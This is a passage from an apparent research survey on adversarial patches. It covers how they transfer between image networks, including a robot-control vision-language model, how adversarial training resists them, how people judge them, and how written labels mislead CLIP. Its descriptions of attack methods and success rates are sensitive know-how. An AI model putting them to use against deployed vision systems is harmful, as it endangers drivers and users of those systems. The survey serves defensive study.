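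Many patches also have to work on pictures that the search never used, and this seems to affect what they look like. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reports that adversarial examples optimised over more models or viewpoints sometimes look more meaningful. The panda perturbation shows no recognisable structure even when magnified. The cat that Athalye altered to be labelled as a computer at many sizes and angles has features that look somewhat like a computer, and the toaster patch has features that look like a toaster. These examples were chosen to illustrate the effect and don't measure it. The patch also differs from the panda perturbation in how much it may change each pixel.

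Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, measured the effect, though with small perturbations. A universal perturbation is a single faint pattern that changes a network's answer on many different pictures. The researchers made patterns targeting ten broad groups of ImageNet categories, including birds, cats and trucks. When magnified, the patterns showed bird heads, cat faces and outlines of vehicles. To check whether these parts mattered, the researchers cut 64 squares at random from a pattern and tested each by itself. The squares that fooled the network most often were those that most resembled the target. Universal patterns still had some effect when shifted sideways, whereas perturbations made for single pictures did no better than chance once shifted by more than eight pixels.

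When Park and colleagues repeated the random-label experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, new networks learned less from universal perturbations than from perturbations made separately for each picture, even though the universal patterns are more recognisable. Networks trained on pictures with universal perturbations classified at most 23.2 per cent of normal photographs correctly, compared with 74.5 per cent for those trained on the separately made perturbations and 10 per cent for guessing. The universal patterns also transferred less well to other networks.

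The new network's accuracy fell from 74.5 to 34.3 per cent when each pattern had to work on 16 pictures instead of one, and to 21.8 per cent with 32 pictures. The patterns began to look obviously like the target only at about 64 pictures. So as the number of pictures grows, the patterns lose most of what a new network can learn from before they show anything a person can recognise. Perhaps a universal pattern concentrates on a few striking parts, such as a beak, which aren't enough for a network to learn the whole category.

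If patches behave like faint perturbations, those made to work in any scene should tend to contain features that people also use, while those made for a single photograph should tend to contain patterns that people find meaningless. This is an extrapolation, because patches can contain strong shapes and colours that faint perturbations cannot.

### Predicting errors with ordinary objects

A patch's likeness to an object is weak evidence by itself, because someone who knows that the patch is classified as "toaster" will find a toaster in it more easily than someone who doesn't. A better test is to use a patch to predict a new error, as Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) did in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*.

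One search for adversarial patches used an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. The search adjusted numbers inside the generator instead of changing pixels directly, so the resulting patches tend to contain textures and objects that a person can describe. The attack targeted the network ResNet-50, and a patch could fill up to a sixteenth of the picture.

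Patches designed to make ResNet-50 mistake bees for flies contained coloured circles. The researchers guessed that the network classified a bee together with colourful balls as a fly, so they looked for an ordinary object with similar circles. When they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee, the network's classification changed from "bee" with 55 per cent confidence to "fly" with 97 per cent. Similarly, adding a blue object could make the network classify an Indian elephant as an African one.

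For each combination, the researchers tried up to ten natural objects in most cases and displayed the six pictures, out of 50, on which the chosen object raised the target's score most, so these figures don't give a success rate. They call the evaluation a proof of concept. It shows that a person can understand some of these errors well enough to reproduce them with an ordinary object, which would be very unlikely if the patch worked only through hidden detail.

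Anyone can recognise the traffic light's coloured circles, but only the network counts them as evidence for a fly. Patches aimed at "barbershop", by contrast, contained the stripes of a barber's pole, which people also use as a cue. Pasting objects can't reveal whether the link between circles and flies comes from the training photographs or from an accident of the weights. The link seems to depend on the bee, since Casper and colleagues found little sign of anything like a traffic light when they generated images that only maximised the "fly" score.

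Other researchers had found copy-and-paste errors in other ways. According to Casper and colleagues, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues collected the visual features that a network responds to in *Activation Atlas* (2019), and compared those it assigned to one category with those it assigned to another. The differences suggested which object to paste in. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Mu and Andreas described individual units of a network with logical combinations of concepts, and report that users can turn these descriptions into copy-and-paste errors with predictable effects. Some of the units responded to several unrelated things. A patch could exploit such a unit by showing one of these things to raise the score of a category that depends on another. People could see the feature, but its effect on that category would be an artefact of the unit's response to unrelated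 things.

Ordinary photographs of the target category have very little effect as patches. When Casper and colleagues tested them, the network gave the target an average probability of 0.0024. The picture of a real toaster also had a weak effect. If adversarial patches contain features that people also use to recognize objects, they must present those features much more strongly than photographs do.

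Some patches are effective without looking much like their target. The researchers added terms to the search that favoured patches that looked realistic and did not look like the target to a classifier. They printed the ten most effective of 100 such patches and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana and a toaster. The average probability of the target was 0.31, but it varied widely between photographs. One patch aimed at "pufferfish" clearly shows a crane, and the network also classifies it as a crane when the patch is presented alone at full size. But its colours and markings resemble a pufferfish, and the researchers suspect that these become more prominent when the patch shrinks and the bird's finer details fade. A person looking at a patch up close may therefore be judging different features from those that affect the network.

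### Transfer between networks

A pattern that is only an artefact of one network should not work on another. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) made ten patches, each aimed at one category, such as "banana" or "electric guitar". They searched for patterns using three older networks together, then tested the patches on many networks not used in the search. Each patch covered 5 per cent of the picture, and the researchers pasted it into 5,000 test photographs with random shifts and rotations.

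| Network | Correct without patch | Correct with patch | Target is top answer | Target among top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (used in the search) | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% | 61.3% |
| ResNet18 (used in the search) | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% | 83.9% |
| SqueezeNet (used in the search) | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% | 92.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% | 48.2% |
| MobileNet | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% | 14.1% |
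| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% | 42.6% |
| Three ResNet-50s trained against small perturbations | 53.5–64.1% | 38.5–49.5% | 0.3–0.5% | 3.4–5.1% |

The patches usually transferred too weakly to make the target category GoogLeNet's top answer, but the target was among its ten highest-scoring categories in 48.2 per cent of cases. Ten categories picked at random from the 1,000 would include it 1 per cent of the time. The patches therefore contain something that separately trained networks also treat as evidence for the target, which is hard to explain if the patterns are only accidents of three sets of weights.

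The last row is evidence against the idea that these patches consist mainly of exaggerated human features. Casper and colleagues cite findings that networks trained against small perturbations tend to learn features that are easier for people to interpret. If the "banana" patch were mainly an exaggerated banana, such networks should respond to it at least as strongly as the others do. They hardly ever chose the target, although the patches still lowered their accuracy by about 13 to 16 points. Covering part of the picture may account for much of that loss. The patches seem to rely largely on patterns that ordinary networks share and that networks trained against perturbations have learned to ignore. The finding may not apply to every patch, because it comes from only ten, all made on small networks.

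In recent results, how well patches transfer between networks varies with how closely the networks are related. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested patches along the edges of traffic signs. They succeeded on other networks up to 74.0 per cent of the time, although the search was not designed for transfer. Patches made on three of the four networks had limited success against the fourth, which had a different architecture. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports strong transfer between the YOLO detectors and Faster R-CNN, which work quite differently, so a change of architecture does not always hinder transfer. The search method also matters. *CAAP* (2026) attacked palmprint recognition on seven architectures. Of the four kinds of patch it compared, those from a plain gradient search transferred worst and most unevenly, which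 the paper interprets as a sign that they depend more on the source network.

The clearest comparison comes from models that control robots. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) used patches made on three vision-language models to attack OpenVLA, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements. OpenVLA completed 68.8 per cent of its simulated tasks without a patch and 49.0 per cent with a random one, so even a random patch did a lot of harm. Patches made on Prismatic-7B, the model OpenVLA is derived from, lowered its success to between 33.2 and 41.4 per cent, depending on the version of the attack. Patches made on LLaVA-1.5, which shares only its language component with OpenVLA, lowered it to between 43.8 and 44.9 per cent. Patches made on an unrelated model were hardly more effective than random ones.

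An adversarial pattern that works on one model may also work on a second model trained from the first one's weights, because the second can retain accidental features of the first. Success on both therefore doesn't show that the pattern has any basis in the data. Success on an unrelated network is much better evidence of that, but it still doesn't show whether the pattern contains features that people also use or is meaningless to them, since it would be expected in either case.

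### Training against small perturbations

The resistant networks in the table went through adversarial training. At each step, a program searches for the small perturbation that most increases the network's loss on a training picture, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that perturbed picture:

minimise over the weights: E[max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y)]

Adversarial training makes a network rely less on features that a small perturbation can reverse. If patches worked only through those features, the same training should also protect against patches.

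Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested defended networks against digital versions of the eyeglass frames and stop-sign stickers, made anew for each network. On ten faces, the version of adversarial training that resisted the frames best left accuracy below 40 per cent under strong attacks. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered faces from 98.9 to below 70 per cent. On stop signs, accuracy with the best version stayed below 50 per cent under the stronger sticker attacks.

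The training did protect against small perturbations. Perturbations of 8 steps out of 255 reduced the undefended network's accuracy to zero, but a face network trained on perturbations that grew gradually to 16 steps kept 73.6 per cent accuracy against them. Yet networks trained in this gradual way resisted the frames even less than those trained in the ordinary way. Wu and colleagues conclude that training against small perturbations prepares a network for the wrong set of changes.

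They then changed Δ to rectangles that each covered part of a training picture. Their program found the position where a plain grey rectangle did the most harm, then filled the rectangle there with an adversarial pattern. Networks trained on these pictures kept over 90 per cent accuracy on stop signs with stickers and still recognised every clean stop sign. The training also gave much better protection against the eyeglass frames, although the rectangles were not shaped like glasses. Practice with strong, local changes seems to matter more than practice with a particular outline.

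These results show that patches don't work only through features that are fragile under slight noise, because a network that has largely stopped relying on such features is still vulnerable. The features it still relies on aren't necessarily ones people use, since a pattern can withstand slight noise and mean nothing to a person. Even if each local score is sensible, an average of the scores can fail when they have no upper limit.

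Wu and colleagues' result appears to conflict with ImageNet-Patch, where adversarially trained networks almost never gave the patch's target. Those patches were made on other networks and aimed at one particular answer, whereas Wu and colleagues searched on the defended network itself and accepted any wrong answer. Adversarial training thus seems to protect a network from the content of other networks' patches without removing its own weaknesses. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarial examples made on adversarially trained networks transfer better than those made on ordinary ones, even between architectures, though its tests were not specific to patches. This may be because adversarially trained networks use mostly features that all networks use, while ordinary networks also use many others.

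### Which account fits which patch

Exaggerated shared features explain much, but not all, of the effect of patches that must work in any scene and on several networks. The toaster patch looks somewhat like a toaster, as this account predicts. But the patches of Pintor and colleagues came from much the same kind of search and failed on adversarially trained networks, which suggests that patterns without meaning for people also contribute a good deal. Casper and colleagues made their patches with an image generator, so the patches contain describable features almost by design. They show that such features are enough to cause errors, but not that ordinary patches rely on them.

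The eyeglass frames provide a clear example of networks using a pattern in their training data. Plain glasses misled networks far less often once the training pictures included them, so the networks had apparently been using glasses as a clue to identity. People can see the glasses too, but they know that a person can take them off. It is less clear whether the printed colours exploit a pattern in the data, because each design was made for one network and one wearer. The stop-sign stickers leave a similar uncertainty. Their black and white blocks look nothing like a speed-limit sign, which is evidence against shared features, but they could exploit either a pattern in photographs of signs or an accident in one small network.

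Sensitivity to position is poor evidence that a pattern is an artefact. Squares tailored to a single photograph, like those that stopped working when Karmon and colleagues moved them by one pixel, seem the most likely to be artefacts. But the single-picture perturbations that Park and colleagues studied were also sensitive to position, and a new network learned the most about real photographs from them.

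Repeating the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues with patches in place of small perturbations could settle much of this. Researchers would paste patches aimed at randomly chosen categories into photographs, relabel each photograph with its patch's target, train a new network on them, and test it on clean images. The work on universal perturbations comes closest to this, but its patterns were faint and covered the whole picture. Each category would need many different patches, because with only one per category the new network could memorise ten or a thousand stickers and learn nothing about bananas or toasters.

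A good score on clean images would also be ambiguous, because a patch can contain a recognisable picture of its target. The researchers would have to sort the patches by whether people can guess the target, and train a separate network on each group. If a network trained only on patches that people can't interpret could still recognise real toasters, those patches would contain real patterns that people miss. If it couldn't, even after training on a wide variety of them, the patches would more probably be artefacts.

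## What people make of the same patterns

Sorting patches by whether people can interpret them requires testing them on people, and the result depends on the task. An experimenter could show someone a photograph of a subway train with a small coloured square in one corner, then ask what the photograph shows, ask them to guess what a network calls it, or measure whether the square slows or biases their answer. The same person might name the train every time, often guess the network's label and be unaffected by the square, so researchers can't infer the result of one task from another.

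People can easily name an object that has an adversarial pattern on it. In *Drivers’ Understanding of Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving Systems*, Garcia, Mishler and colleagues (2022) used the method of Eykholt and colleagues to cover a stop sign with a multicoloured transparent film. They asked 205 students how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, that the image showed a stop sign. The average was 4.92, compared with 4.96 for the clean sign, even though the film covered more of the sign than a few stickers would.

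### Guessing the network's label

The main evidence on guessing comes from the 2019 version of *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. Zhou and Firestone told people about a machine that names pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers, then asked them to guess its answers. Seven of their eight experiments took this form, including Experiment 6, the one that used visible patches.

For that experiment, the researchers took 22 photographs with a LaVAN square in the bottom right corner. Karmon and colleagues had designed these small patterns to leave the main object uncovered. Each square had made the network Inception v3 give the target label with more than 75 per cent confidence. The researchers recruited 200 people online and kept 195 after excluding those who had clicked through too fast or not finished. For each photograph, people chose between the network's label and a label drawn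 at random from those of the other photographs. Each label came with five ordinary pictures of the category, so someone looking at the subway train would see "milk can" with five milk cans, and perhaps "jaguar" with five jaguars.

Of these people, 87 per cent picked the network's label more often than chance, and the group as a whole did so for each of the 22 photographs. If everyone had guessed, only about 42 per cent of them would be expected to get more than 11 out of 22 right, and the odds of all 22 photographs coming out above 50 per cent would be roughly one in four million.

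"Subway train" was not an option, so people could choose "milk can" without mistaking the train for one, as long as something in the picture seemed closer to a milk can than to the other label. That was probably the square, since Karmon and colleagues had noticed that their squares sometimes look like miniature versions of the target. But some people may have matched the label to the scene instead, for example by linking a metal train with a metal can, and the experiment did not include the same photographs without the square to check this.

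### How strong the agreement is

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to measuring agreement with a network by counting the people who beat chance, because that count ignores how far they beat it. In one experiment, people chose among 48 labels for each of 48 images. Guessing would give one match on average, so anyone with two matches counted as agreeing with the network. About 45 per cent of blindfolded people would also have counted as agreeing. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on even half of the images.

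They calculated the average share of images on which people chose the network's label. In the table, "fooling images" are artificial patterns that show no real object but that a network confidently labels as one.

| What people saw | Their options | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images | Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images | Network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
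| Fooling images | 48 labels, guess the network's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static | Eight images for one label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | Nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a LaVAN square | Network's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Computer models of solid objects with altered surfaces | Network's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

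The digits illustrate the objection best. Almost nine in ten people did better than chance, but on average they were right only 16 per cent of the time, compared with the 11 per cent expected from guessing.

For the LaVAN squares, people averaged 73.5 per cent, or about 16 photographs out of 22. If we assume, as a simplification, that a person either knows the network's answer or flips a coin, they would need to know it for 47 per cent of the photographs to reach this score. That is far less impressive than "87 per cent of people and every image", but the score is still one of the two highest averages among the four experiments with two options. People did much worse with the solid objects, whose misleading texture covered the whole surface, although they had example photographs there too.

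When choosing among 48 labels, people scored practically the same whether Zhou and Firestone asked them to guess the machine's answer or to say what the image was. People may therefore just pick the label that fits best, without needing any theory of how the machine works. Zhou and Firestone argue that a network can do no more than this either. A classifier has no way to distinguish looking like a thing from appearing to be that thing, and the people in these experiments had no way to do so either.

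On this view, a person and a network may agree that the square looks like a milk can, and the only difference is that the person can also say it isn't one. This explains how people can guess the network's label and still be certain that they are looking at a train. It can't be the whole difference, though, because patches also make detectors miss people and objects that the detectors could have reported.

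### Harder alternatives

People can often reject a random label easily. Someone who sees a yellowish blob can choose "bagel" over "pinwheel" on colour alone. Zhou and Firestone therefore also asked people to choose between the network's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". Average agreement with the network fell from 74.2 to 61.6 per cent but stayed above chance. Dujmović and colleagues replied that the network's second choice needn't be the most tempting alternative for a person, because the network typically assigned more than 99 per cent of the probability to its first choice.

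They therefore chose the competing labels by eye. One fooling image contains a bright orange curve, and the network calls it a volcano. The other options were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, which can all show a bright orange curve too. They did the same for nine more images and gave 100 people the four options for each. People agreed with the network 28.5 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 25 per cent. Another 100 people, who saw the same images with three random labels instead of the competing ones, agreed 49.8 per cent of the time. If people either know the answer or guess, these scores correspond to knowing about 5 per cent of the answers with competing labels and 33 per cent with random ones.

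The researchers picked the competing labels because they shared the image's most obvious feature, so a large drop is unsurprising. But all four labels are also among the network's 1,000 categories, and it still chooses "volcano" with over 99 per cent confidence. People seem to notice the orange curve and treat it as weak evidence for several things, while the network treats the image as conclusive evidence for one. The network could be giving the curve more weight than people do, or it could be using another detail that means nothing to them.

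How well people can guess the network's label depends as much on the choice of image as on the choice of labels. Dujmović and colleagues had 100 people pick the most and least convincing of five fooling images for each category. With random labels as alternatives, people scored well above chance on the convincing images and below chance on the unconvincing ones. The network was equally confident about both, so its confidence is a poor guide to whether people will see any resemblance. The researchers also made static-like images by starting from random pixels and following the gradient. When people were asked which of three images contained the target, they did not score above chance for any of them.

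None of these harder tests used patches, so we don't know how far the 73.5 per cent for LaVAN squares would fall. A harder test with patches would be simple to run. For the square on the subway train, the options might be "milk can", "bucket", "cocktail shaker" and "water jug". People would drop to about 25 per cent if they had chosen "milk can" only because the square looked grey and metallic, but would do much better if they could see the shape of a milk can in it.

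Easy tests are also useful because, as Lepori and Firestone point out, people often know more than they can report. Some patients with damage to the visual part of the brain can't describe a line but can say whether it is horizontal or vertical when they have to choose. A forced choice can reveal such partial knowledge, and an easy alternative makes the test more sensitive. Random labels are therefore suitable for testing whether people can tell anything about a patch's target, and competing labels for testing whether they can tell enough to identify it. People have succeeded with the LaVAN squares only in the test with random labels.

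### The knowable-noise conjecture

Zhou and Firestone generalised their results into what they call the "knowable noise" conjecture. It has three conditions:

- The attack produces noise that a physical sensor, such as the eye, can detect.
- The adversarial image is robust and also works on other systems.
- The attacked system recognises a wide range of images as accurately as people do.

When all three conditions hold, they expect that the attack will tend to produce images that people judge to resemble the target. The panda perturbation fails the first two, and they doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in it, even in a forced choice.

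The toaster patch fits the conjecture well. Brown and colleagues made it to work in any scene and on several networks, and it looks somewhat like a toaster. The stop-sign stickers look nothing like a speed-limit sign, but they aren't a counterexample, because the classifier they fooled distinguished only 17 kinds of road sign and so fails the third condition. The eyeglass frames aren't a counterexample either, because the networks could only recognise faces. The conjecture is therefore quite narrow and doesn't apply to many of the specialised systems that people have attacked with patches.

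The conjecture is also vague about what counts as resemblance. Dujmović and colleagues came close to testing it in an experiment with 20 fooling images to which at least nine out of ten networks gave the same label. When the alternative labels were random, people chose the networks' label more often than chance, as the conjecture predicts. When the alternatives were competing labels, people chose it slightly less often than chance. Any two networks agreed more than 90 per cent of the time, so the images transferred very well between networks without becoming easier for people to identify.

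The experiment does not fairly refute the conjecture, though, because the first author had already removed images that simply depicted their target, and those would have supported it most. Some of the ten networks, such as AlexNet, are also much less accurate than people. The experiment does undermine the hope that any pattern that transfers between networks is one people can identify among close alternatives.

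Training a network to resist small perturbations doesn't necessarily make its mistakes more human-like, even though such networks tend to learn features that people can interpret. Reznik and Sipper (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four of these classifiers on images designed to make each one disagree with another model. The classifiers predicted individual people's choices 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time, about as well as a coin toss. The majority view of other people predicted the same choices 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time. Because people largely agreed with one another, the classifiers' low scores can't be due to meaningless images.

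Images built to provoke disagreement will exaggerate it compared with everyday pictures, and the images used here were not patches. The gap was smaller across 17 further models, which agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. Still, if resistant networks use evidence so differently from people, a patch made on one of them might not look like its target either.

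### Whether the pattern affects people who aren't guessing

People can work out a machine's answer by deliberate reasoning, so a correct guess doesn't show that the pattern changed what they saw. Two studies looked for such a change, but with slight perturbations. In one, Elsayed and colleagues showed people altered photographs for about 63 milliseconds and made them choose between two labels, such as "dog" and "cat". The alteration made people a little more likely to choose the label it was designed to produce. According to Dujmović and colleagues, it lowered human accuracy by less than 10 per cent, while networks misclassified the same kind of image with high confidence.

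Veerabadran and colleagues' first experiment also used brief displays, each followed by a mask, a second image that cuts short the processing of the first. People chose between the photograph's true category and the one the perturbation was aimed at. As a control, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph, which keeps its strength and overall texture but removes most of its effect on networks. People chose the false category more often with the upright perturbation, so their errors weren't caused only by noise making the picture harder to see.

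These studies address a different question from Zhou and Firestone's. Participants didn't have to interpret the perturbation or even notice it, and the researchers showed the images briefly so that a weak influence could be detected in people's answers. They also adapted the perturbations to human vision by running the images through a model of the retina during the search. The results therefore show that a faint signal can influence a person's decision when it is designed to survive the eye's processing, but not what happens when a person sees a cue clearly and has time to dismiss it.

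The same design would suit patches. An experimenter could flash a photograph of a banana beside the toaster patch, ask "banana or toaster?", and compare the answers with those for an upside-down patch. The patch works best on networks when it is close to upright, so turning it over should weaken its effect. More "toaster" answers with the upright patch, or slower "banana" answers, would suggest that people take in the patch's meaning and then discount it, much as they do with a conflicting written word. If orientation made no difference, people would probably be dismissing the patch before its meaning could affect their answers.

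Human studies of physical attacks have mostly measured whether the attacks look odd. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (2023), 126 people looked at each image for 2.5 seconds while a device recorded their eye movements about 60 times a second, then rated how natural it looked on a five-point scale. People judging naturalness have a reason to search for anything strange, so their gaze may differ a good deal from that of a driver who only wants to know whether to stop.

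Dutta and Zhang tested detection more directly. They showed pairs of clean and altered images to 28 people with a background in machine learning and asked which image, if either, was adversarial. People identified 94.5 per cent of the images altered by a comparison method called MPGD, but only 4.2 per cent of those with Dutta and Zhang's own low-visibility patches. Even experts who are looking for a patch can miss one that blends in. If they do, their unchanged answer doesn't show how they would weigh a patch they had noticed.

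### What drivers expect

People in the guessing experiments knew that the machine had got something wrong, but a driver in a partly automated car has no such warning. In the stop-sign study, Garcia and colleagues also asked the 205 students whether current AI technology would classify each image as a stop sign. The average rating out of 5 was 4.50 for the clean sign and 4.15 for the altered one. The students expected the film to make the sign harder for the AI to recognize than it was for them, but most still expected the AI to recognize it.

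Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2025) found no such caution in a follow-up with more kinds of sign and attack, *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs*. They used 11 kinds of road sign in four versions: clean, with a small perturbation, with a visible attack, and with the pixels scrambled. They asked 166 drivers to rate, from 1 to 7, their own ability to recognise each image and the AI's. The combined ratings averaged 6.16 for clean signs, 6.16 for small perturbations, 6.15 for visible attacks and 2.54 for scrambled images. Drivers rated the AI slightly lower than themselves overall, but the researchers found no sign that an attack lowered the AI's rating more than the drivers' ratings of themselves.

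The scrambled images may partly explain why the caution disappeared, because a sign with some odd colours looks easy next to one that nobody can read. The survey also took almost an hour and involved 176 ratings on the same kind of question, and the researchers acknowledge that people may have grown tired.

Both studies conclude that people overestimate AI. Their benchmark, an accuracy of 0 per cent, comes from the 2017 work of Eykholt and colleagues and was not measured on the studies' own images. It applies to the classifier that the attack was designed for. When Lu and colleagues ran two ordinary detectors on stickered signs from the same project, the detectors found them about as well as real ones. People who say that "current AI technology" would recognise the sign are therefore wrong about some systems and may be right about others. The evidence is firmer that people expect a machine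 to be able to read whatever they can read themselves.

In *Human Drivers’ Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023) studied how drivers interpret an attack when they see its consequences. Their 100 participants first rated pictures of a stop sign altered with the ShapeShifter method and of a road with a "dirty" patch, a pattern that looks like dirt but makes a lane-keeping system swerve. They rated the altered pictures lower than the clean ones, so they had noticed the difference. But on average they still leaned towards expecting the AI to handle the altered scenes, and they were more confident about the dirty road than about the sign.

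Each person then watched one of two simulated drives. In one, the car overshot the altered stop sign. Nearly all of the 57 people who watched it said the car stopped at the sign, and only three mentioned that the sign had been tampered with. In the other drive, the car swerved across the road and hit a truck. Of the 43 people who saw this, 28 blamed some error or confusion in the AI and 24 mentioned the state of the road, which several thought was icy or wet. On average, neither group believed the event was a deliberate attack.

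These drivers explained the patch from their own experience of roads, where a dark smear suggests ice, a danger to the tyres rather than the camera. The stop-sign result is less clear, because the sign may have been too small in the video for people to see the alteration, and human drivers often overshoot stop signs too.

In driving simulators, people face something closer to a real decision. Colorado State University's *Take the wheel or let the car drive autonomously?* describes a simulator study with four kinds of attack, one of which used stickers to stop the car from recognising a stop sign. Across all four, some drivers took over, while others left the car in control and had collisions. In *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations from the car help drivers understand what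 is going wrong. They found, in preliminary results, that the benefit depends on the type of attack.

### Predicting an error by looking

To predict a model's error by looking at a scene, a person has to judge whether a pattern will mislead the model and, if so, what the model will answer. People have shown some skill at predicting the answer, mainly when the list of options is short and the wrong ones are easy to reject.

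Zhou and Firestone suggest that such short lists occur in practice. For example, a person who sees odd marks on a speed-limit sign knows that the machine's answer is probably another speed limit. But in the nearest equivalent, their own experiment with altered digits, people chose the machine's answer from nine options only 16 per cent of the time on average. Digits resemble one another, so they are hard to choose between, like the labels that Dujmović and colleagues chose by eye, and a short list helps only if its options look different.

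Practice might improve people's guesses. In the experiment with coloured static, accuracy rose steadily over the eight trials, and Zhou and Firestone take this as a sign that people can learn to decipher such images. But all eight images stayed on the screen throughout while people matched them to one label after another, so they could have improved by ruling out images they had already used.

Experiment 6 could not test whether people can tell that a pattern will mislead a model, because every photograph in it came from a successful attack. Many attacks fail. On a picture of a banana, for instance, Karmon and colleagues' "baseball" square did very well and their "volcano" square did poorly. A person might recognise both objects without knowing that the baseball would work better. To test whether people can tell the difference, researchers could mix successful squares with failed ones and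 ordinary stickers, and ask people which would change the network's answer.

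## Written words and patterns shown to vision-language models and robots

People may struggle to say what a patch looks like, but anyone who can read knows what a paper label says. In 2021, researchers stuck a label reading "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, and CLIP, a model that matches pictures to written descriptions, classified the apple as an iPod, according to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*. A person understands the label and still says "apple". CLIP had learned to read, but the 2017 road-sign classifier almost certainly had not, so the LOVE and HATE stickers on the stop sign could affect it only as shapes.

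### How CLIP matches pictures and words

CLIP has one network for images and another for text. OpenAI trained them on pictures from the internet and their accompanying text. Training raises the score between each picture and its own text and lowers the score between that picture and the texts of other pictures. To use CLIP as a classifier, someone writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of an apple", and takes the caption with the highest score as the answer.

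Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, approximate this score as

logit = (x · Wt) / (|x| |t|)

Here x is the list of features that the image network computes from the picture, t is the list of numbers that the text network computes from the caption, and W is a grid of learned weights. The product Wt has one entry for each image feature, so each caption gives every feature a weight. The features depend only on the picture, so CLIP computes the same features whether the user wants to know what the object is or what the label says.

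Goh and colleagues found that many neurons in the image network respond both to a thing and to its written name. One responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and an image of the word "spider". Another responds to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. Training probably encourages this, because a photograph of a shop front often comes with text that names the shop, so reading the sign helps match the photograph to its text. But if a neuron responds in the same way to the word and the thing, the caption's weights apply equally to both, so writing the word on something else raises the score for the thing.

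To measure the effect, the researchers printed a short text eight times over each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They ran the pictures through a simple classifier trained on CLIP's features, which got 74.2 per cent of unaltered photographs right.

| Text added | Category it was meant to produce | Pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
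| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

Text can work by association as well as by naming the category, as "meow" does for a cat and dollar signs do for "piggy bank". The success rates don't describe an average word, because the researchers looked for texts that would work, either by inspecting neurons or by trying short category names. Still, the best attacks succeeded 97 per cent of the time, which Goh and colleagues consider competitive with the toaster patch, though the two were tested on different models. The attacks needed no gradient search, and photographs of handwriting often worked too.

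Other users of CLIP soon found that better-worded captions made these mistakes much less common. The image features must therefore still contain considerable evidence for the apple that a choice between "apple" and "iPod" does not reveal.

### Conflicting words slow people down

Psychologists have long studied how people deal with words that conflict with what they see. In the Stroop task, based on experiments J. R. Stroop published in 1935, people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. In picture-word interference experiments, they name a drawing that has a conflicting word printed across it, such as an apple with the word "pear". The word slows them down, but they seldom say it instead of the object's name. A word related to the object typically delays them more than an unrelated one, so they must be taking in its meaning.

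When Goh and colleagues gave CLIP the Stroop task, it made errors very often. They point out that people can slow down to cope with the harder task, but CLIP can't.

These experiments show that a word written on a drawing can delay people's answers without changing them. The word's influence also depends on the task. A person who identifies the labeled fruit as an apple would say "iPod" at once if asked to read the label. CLIP cannot adjust its image features to the question in this way, because it computes them before comparing them with any caption.

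The comparison is a little unfair to CLIP, since people in these experiments know they are supposed to name the picture or the ink colour. CLIP receives only a picture and a list of captions, which doesn't specify whether the object or the writing matters. A person asked to match the labelled apple to "apple" or "iPod" without further explanation might reasonably ask which was meant.

### The attention heads that carry text

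Many versions of CLIP use a vision transformer as the image network, which divides the picture into squares. An extra token, the class token, gathers information from the squares and becomes the summary that CLIP compares with captions. Each layer has several attention mechanisms, called heads, that run in parallel, each with its own weights for how much the class token takes from each square.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) investigated where in the network information about a written word enters the class token, which summarises the image. They added a wrong word to photographs from 100 ImageNet categories, then trained simple classifiers to predict either the object or the word from the class token after each layer. Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the network. Accuracy for the word stayed low in the first half, then rose sharply and ended above 99 per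 cent.

Hufe and colleagues also measured how much of each head's attention to the picture went to the squares with text. In the smallest model, a few heads in the second half gave the text a far larger share than the rest did, and accuracy for the word started to climb quickly only after the layers that contained them. When the researchers shifted these heads' attention away from the picture and onto the class token itself, the word had less effect on CLIP's answer. Shifting it the other way gave the word more effect. These heads therefore help to cause the error.

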